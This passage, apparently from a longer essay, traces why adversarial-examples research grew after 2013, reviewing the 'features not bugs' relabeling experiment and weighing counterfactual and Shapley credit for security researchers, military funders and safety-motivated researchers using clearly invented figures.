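Solving the toy problem may still be a necessary step. A pirate who can crop a picture can also alter its pixels slightly, so if researchers cannot protect a model from small changes by an attacker who knows everything about it, they cannot protect it from the same attacker with more freedom. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), a position paper, reports that the toy problem remains largely unsolved and argues, much as Carlini did, that language models present harder problems. These are good reasons to keep working on small perturbations, but they do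 not make such perturbations a likely threat.

Worst-case tests can also reveal faults that matter when nobody is attacking, which is why safety researchers value them. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an error found by an adversary is still worth removing if possible.

The reply that has strengthened most since 2018 is that a threat that was once academic may now be practical. Biggio concedes that attacks on machine learning "seemed a toy/academic issue" at first, but points out that language models have given attackers more to target and that companies are now deploying AI agents. Security specialists regularly study attacks before criminals use them, so a lack of incidents in 2018 does not show that their concern was insincere. But this reply can explain only part of the field's growth, because the number of papers was already rising rapidly by 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and most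 of those papers were about image classifiers.

### Bugs or features

Some researchers wanted to know why adversarial examples exist. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), from Mądry's group at MIT, begin *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by noting that the reasons for adversarial examples "remain unclear", and they describe no attacker with anything to gain.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the correct label:

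E [ y · f(x) ] > 0.

It is robustly useful if that remains true after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Ordinary training encourages a network to use anything that predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore proposed that networks learn many predictive patterns too faint for people to see, and that adversarial perturbations work by changing them. A small perturbation can reverse such a pattern, but it might leave a feature like the shape of a cat's ears still useful for predicting the label.

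Their main experiment tested this by building a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a new label for it, such as "cat".
2. Find a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the photograph "cat".
3. Save the altered photograph, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

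If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should learn nothing about real cats from them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet. In one experiment they chose each new label at random. In another they gave every photograph of a given class the same new label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
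|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, one new label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network scored 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10 percent. This is the most striking result, because everything a person can see in the training photographs points to the wrong answer. A network that learned to recognize dogs by their shape would call them cats in the test, so the new network must have learned something about real cats from the perturbations.

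The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs probably learn many of the same faint patterns, so a change that reverses those patterns fools all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabeled photographs. Adversarial examples made for the original network worked most often on the designs that learned most from these photographs.

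Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use such patterns, and Gabriel Goh found that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the version with random labels. Both were among seven researchers who replicated, extended and discussed the results. Justin Gilmer took part, as did Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks, who both also worked on AI safety.

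The puzzle has attracted people with little interest in attackers. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects it to the old philosophical question of how to tell which patterns in past observations will continue. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival answer to MIT's. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap.

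The MIT paper lists funding from the National Science Foundation, several technology companies and an industry fellowship, but none from a military agency or safety funder. One paper cannot show how common curiosity was as a motive. Gilmer and colleagues cite nine follow-up papers that did not have a security motive and seventy that treat resistance to small perturbations as an improvement in security. They were looking for papers of the second kind, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that curiosity was the stated motive of only a minority of papers.

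### Cheap experiments and clear scores

A researcher could also choose the subject for its free materials and clear scores. Gilmer and colleagues say the number of papers on small perturbations shows that measurable rules encourage follow-up research.

Realistic experiments were much harder to arrange. Apruzzese and colleagues report that researchers struggle to find a complete machine learning system they are free to attack, or to build a realistic one. This affected security specialists too. Of the 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about attacks on machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Only three gave the cost of an attack or defense in dollars, and none measured the human effort involved, although a real attacker would care about both.

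Those 88 papers amount to about 29 a year. Anderson's total of 2,300 papers in six years averages about 380 a year, and output was rising. The leading security conferences therefore published less than a tenth of the research, even though most papers at the time cited security as a reason.

Adversarial examples attracted researchers for reasons beyond convenience, since many other problems in image recognition used the same free photographs and had equally clear scores. The failure was surprising, the low scores left plenty of room for improvement, and the danger was easy to describe in a paper's introduction. The researchers and the networks they studied came from the deep learning boom.

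The 2018 critique gave researchers who mainly wanted to stop real attackers a reason to change their experiments, and some did study phishing pages and commercial malware detectors. But in 2026 the best-known ranking of image defenses still uses CIFAR-10 photographs and a maximum change of 8 out of 255 to each pixel value. Researchers kept working on this measurable problem partly because they had not solved it.

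Most papers on defenses gave security as their reason. Security also drove the work itself in research on spam, phishing and malware, where experiments start from what attackers can and want to do. In most research on images, security specialists contributed the testing methods, but the problem came from deep learning, and no known attacker has needed to solve it.

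## What would have happened without each group

Nobody can rerun the years since 2013 without security researchers, the Pentagon or people worried about advanced AI, so any estimate of a group's counterfactual credit rests on indirect evidence. Three tests help:

- **Timing:** Did the group act before the field's rapid growth began, around 2017?
- **Replacement:** Would other people soon have done the same work?
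- **Direction:** Did the group change what researchers studied, or how well they studied it, rather than how many papers they wrote?

### What independent discoveries show

Scientists have often made the same discovery independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers focus on the problem. In an earlier paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Adversarial examples research fits this view well. Two groups found gradient attacks on neural networks in 2013, two teams independently trained networks together with their proofs, and four teams used unlabeled data at the same time.

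Merton also warned that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has identified well. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others tried and failed. If it takes twenty competent people to make a solution likely, a funder who cuts the number to two may get no solution for years. So when two teams have the same idea, that is good evidence that the field could have lost either team and still had the idea, but much weaker evidence that it could have lost the whole community around them.

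A repeated discovery can still be useful, because scientists often overlook the first one. For example, the malware group's 2013 paper drew far less attention than the one by Szegedy's team.

Most discoveries have no such backup. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure how often researchers beat each other to a result. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already anticipated their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 percent. A study of protein structures found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9 percent of them. If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is p each year, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years is (1 − p)²⁰, or 54 to 67 percent for p between 2 and 3 percent.

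Important problems attract more people, so for these Clancy supposes a 10 percent chance each year that someone else makes the discovery. That leaves only a 12 percent chance that nobody makes it within 20 years. But the chance that someone makes it within three years is only 27 percent, so a discovery that is nearly certain eventually can still be unlikely soon. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of scientific knowledge is robust, while the branches and twigs could easily have grown differently.

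In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for groups of influential papers that had displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cited the new work and stopped citing the old. For example, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each reformulated the same results by Kurt Gödel. Li, Lin and Wu found many such groups and concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, though funding affects how and when they happen. But papers can displace the same earlier work without making the same discovery. The study's main data also leave out conference papers, and all twelve landmark papers on adversarial examples appeared at conferences.

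According to Clancy, the ideas with the fewest backups are those whose importance becomes clear only afterward, because few people are looking for them. Machine learning may have many such ideas. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) studied 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, the conference that published a third of the landmark papers. It found almost no correlation between reviewers' scores and a citation-based measure of how far each paper redirected later research. This is only weak evidence, because reviewers also judge whether a paper is correct and clear. But if experts can't recognize an influential idea when they read it, probably few other teams are racing to publish it.

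### Security researchers

Security researchers pass the timing test easily, since they were attacking neural networks by 2013.

Without security researchers, deep learning researchers would still have known about adversarial examples, because Szegedy's team found them independently. They would also have learned that defenses often fail, because teams at Google and DeepMind exposed some of the failures.

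The large re-evaluations were harder to replace, since Carlini worked on all of them and designers had little reason to break their own defenses. Others could have done this work, but it would probably have taken several of them, and more time. In that respect Carlini fits Merton's description of a scientific genius as someone who does alone what would otherwise take a considerable number of other scientists, whether or not the word itself suits him.

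It is unclear whether there would have been more or fewer papers without the security researchers. If nobody had broken defensive distillation, researchers might have considered the problem solved and moved on, in which case the security researchers kept the field going. Or designers might have kept publishing weak defenses that nobody checked, and the literature might now be even larger.

The effect on quality is clearer, because security researchers brought explicit threat models and adaptive attacks. But much work was still wasted. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that researchers spent a decade on ad hoc defenses without rigorous, standardized tests, and that most of these defenses were flawed and added little measurable progress. Without the security researchers, the field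 would have made the same mistakes and taken longer to discover them.

### Military programs

GARD began two years too late to explain the field's growth. The earlier army and air force grants came soon enough, but their recipients had other possible funders.

Military money as a whole may still have made a difference. Any single military grant for computer security may have been dispensable, while all of them together kept enough specialists employed that a few took an interest in adversarial examples. Merton gave science funders a similar warning. A government that finds several teams working on one problem may cancel all but one to avoid "wasteful duplication", and then discover that one team was not enough.

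GARD tried to change the field's direction, but most researchers continued to alter digital photographs. It therefore had only a small effect, mostly on the minority who wanted to study physical attacks.

### People motivated by safety

The evidence from timing is mixed. The first safety grants came before the rapid growth, but little of that money can have gone to adversarial examples research, and most of the later grants came well after the growth had begun.

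Paper counts may well understate what safety-motivated people contributed. Some of their money supported young professors and students, who may stay in the field for decades and train others. A team with safety funding developed one of the first two methods for training certifiably robust networks, and later a much tighter bound. Safety researchers also chose problems that few others wanted, such as building a story filter that never misses an injury, or making a Go program lose to a weak player. By Clancy's reasoning, few other teams would have done this work, so a paper on an unusual problem may deserve more counterfactual credit than one that raises a CIFAR-10 score by a point, which another team would soon have done.

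The first reason to doubt that these contributions were essential is that other researchers were doing similar work in many cases. Wong and Kolter had the other method for certified training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* mentions that Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind were exploiting an in-house copy of the Go program AlphaZero at about the same time as the attack on KataGo. The people who received Open Philanthropy's grants had all worked on adversarial examples before.

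Some safety researchers have argued that work on robustness has little counterfactual value. The same FAR.AI post, from 2023, calls adversarial robustness "a relatively crowded area" and recommends choosing projects selectively. It also says that researchers focused on existential risk had given the subject comparatively little attention. If that is right, they cannot have caused much of its growth.

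Critch argues in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that companies will pay for robustness whatever safety researchers do, because they can't sell products that fail when conditions change. Critch rates the neglect of robustness research at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and predicts 1 for 2030. The exception is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Critch thinks robustness had been somewhat neglected there and gives the AI safety movement part of the credit for the improvement.

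Critch's argument is about changed conditions, however, and it is weaker for adversarial examples. A company soon hears about failures that affect ordinary customers, but it has less reason to look for failures that appear only when someone searches for them.

Safety researchers have had a similar dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots using people's judgments of their answers. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that if other people would have developed the method anyway, alignment researchers' work on it had made no net difference. The reply was that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." This is fair, and it applies to adversarial examples too, but it justifies crediting researchers only with the value of the time they saved and of whatever they did differently. For certified training,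 the time saved was probably a few months.

The larger effect of safety-motivated researchers may have been on what the field studied. They helped move some of it away from small changes to photographs and toward attacks without a size limit, attacks on superhuman game programs and, after 2022, attacks on chatbots. This shift probably added few papers before 2023, so it counts for much more under the direction test than in any measure of volume.

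### Two ways to divide the credit

The replacement test looks at one group at a time, and it can give strange results when several groups are involved. Let v stand for the output of the field when a particular set of groups is present. The simplest measure of a group's contribution is its last-in credit:

last-in credit = v(all groups) − v(all groups except this one).

Last-in credit is the counterfactual credit discussed so far, and it measures what would have been lost without the group. But the credits of different groups need not add up to the value of what they achieved together. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, who both invented calculus. Without either one, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so each gets a last-in credit of zero and nobody gets credit for calculus. The two teams that invented certified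 training are in much the same position.

The total can also be too high. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that would do 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that would do 10. The large project would fail if either of them withdrew, so each gets a last-in credit of 15, and the credits add up to 30, twice the good the project does. If Alice and Bob each try to maximize their own last-in credit, they will choose the large project, although the two smaller ones would do 20 units of good in total.

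Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory. Imagine that the groups arrive one at a time, and write down how much each adds to the output on arrival. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

Shapley credit = average over all orders of [ v(earlier arrivals plus this group) − v(earlier arrivals) ].

These credits always add up to the total, and interchangeable groups get equal amounts, so Newton and Leibniz get half each, as do Alice and Bob.

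Shapley credit also gives something to funders who could have replaced one another. Suppose Carlini and Wagner needed money from just one of their five funders to write their 2016 paper, and any of the five would have been enough. Each funder's last-in credit is then zero, but its Shapley credit is one thirtieth of the paper, because it makes the difference only when the researchers arrive first and it arrives second. The researchers get the remaining five sixths.

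Shapley credit has its own problems and can mislead someone making a decision. If Bob has already paid for half of the large project and can't get the money back, Alice will do 15 units of good by completing the project and 10 by choosing a smaller one. Her equal share of the large project is 7.5, which makes it look like the worse choice. Defenders of the Shapley value reply that she should treat Bob's payment as fixed and recalculate, but then she is using last-in credit.

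The result also depends on how one defines the groups. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders lead 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination service. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of those people. If it counts as ten agencies, all necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000, although nobody has done anything different.

### An invented example

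This example uses invented figures to show how the two measures work. The three groups are security (S), military programs (D) and people motivated by safety (A). Security includes both the specialists and the machine learning researchers who took up the subject because of possible attackers. Suppose the field's actual output is 100, and that without any of these groups, machine learning researchers would still have produced 40 because they were curious.

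| Groups present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 40 |
| D | 45 |
| A | 50 |
| D and A | 55 |
| S | 80 |
| S and D | 88 |
| S and A | 90 |
| S, D and A | 100 |

The three groups together account for 60 units. Security's last-in credit is 100 − 55 = 45, the military's is 100 − 90 = 10, and safety's is 100 − 88 = 12. These credits add up to 67, which is 7 more than 60, because the groups help one another. Military programs add only 5 units on their own but 10 when the other two groups are present, perhaps because there are then more good researchers to hire.

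The Shapley credit for each group is the average of what it adds across the six possible orders of arrival. Security adds 40 in the two orders where it comes first, 43 when it follows the military alone, 40 when it follows safety alone, and 45 in the two orders where it comes last. The average is 253/6, or about 42.2. The same calculation gives the military about 7.2 and safety about 10.7, and the three add up to exactly 60 before rounding.

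Regrouping matters little in this case. If military programs and safety count as a single group, they get 17.5 together instead of 17.8.

### The assumption that decides the result

The 40 units for curiosity are a guess, and a skeptic could reasonably choose a higher number. Adversarial examples were surprising, took few resources to study, and were discovered just as deep learning was expanding. If curiosity alone would have produced 70 units, and every gain from adding groups were half as large, last-in credit would fall to 22.5, 5 and 6, and Shapley credit to about 21.1, 3.6 and 5.3. Security would still rank first among the groups, but curiosity alone would account for most of the output.

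Halving every gain is a weak test because it can't change the ranking. A stronger test is to assume that curious researchers would have replaced security's work in particular, since many machine learning authors who mention attackers in their introductions might have written nearly the same papers for another reason. This test adds 31.5 to every output in the table that does not include S and leaves the others unchanged. The starting point becomes 71.5, almost the same as in the weaker test, but security's Shapley credit drops to 10.7, level with safety's.

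| Shapley credit | Curiosity gives 40 | Curiosity gives 70, all gains halved | Curiosity gives 71.5, by replacing security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 42.2 | 21.1 | 10.7 |
| Military | 7.2 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Safety | 10.7 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| No group | 40.0 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

Whether security drove the growth therefore depends mostly on what machine learning researchers would have done if nobody had mentioned attackers. The choice between last-in and Shapley credit matters much less, since both give the same ranking in the first two versions. In the third, security's last-in credit is 13.5, just ahead of safety's 12. Safety ranks ahead of the military because the invented figures make its contribution larger at every step. Someone who thought DARPA's free tools had brought many people into the field could choose figures that reverse that order.

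The evidence about the crucial assumption is mixed. Two points favor a high figure for curiosity. The researchers who made the subject famous did not mention a threat, and the growth followed their discovery rather than the earlier work on spam. But most later papers on defenses cited security as the reason for the work, and a subject with no stated danger might have attracted fewer students and less money. Of the eight outputs in the example, only the last, with every group present, can be compared with what actually happened.

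The example also treats output as a single quantity. If output means the number of papers, a group gets a lot of credit for inspiring a hundred worthless defenses and none for improving the field's standards. Measuring useful knowledge instead would favor those who broke defenses, and probably those who worked on certificates or neglected problems. It would count against whoever encouraged the many small variations on the standard experiments.

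### People with two motives

Both measures depend on each person belonging to only one group, but many of the main researchers do not. Wagner and Song, for instance, are security specialists who accepted grants from a safety funder.

Last-in credit is a better guide here than Shapley credit because it shows whether the work depended on a given motive. Suppose a researcher with both a security motive and a safety motive writes ten papers. If either motive would have been enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, and each has a last-in credit of zero. If the researcher needed both, removing either one loses all ten papers, and each has a last-in credit of ten. Shapley credit is five for each motive in both cases.

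A researcher's earlier career can help show whether they would have done the same work without concern about AI risk. Carlini and Wagner were already working in computer security, so they would very likely have broken the same defenses even if they had never heard of AI risk. The researchers who attacked KataGo had no obvious security reason for it, and most of them would probably have worked on something else if they hadn't been concerned about advanced AI. Steinhardt's case is less clear. Steinhardt's 2015 essay on AI safety came more than two years before the first certified defense, and without a concern about safety Steinhardt might have chosen another subject. Wong and Kolter would still have published their own certified defense.
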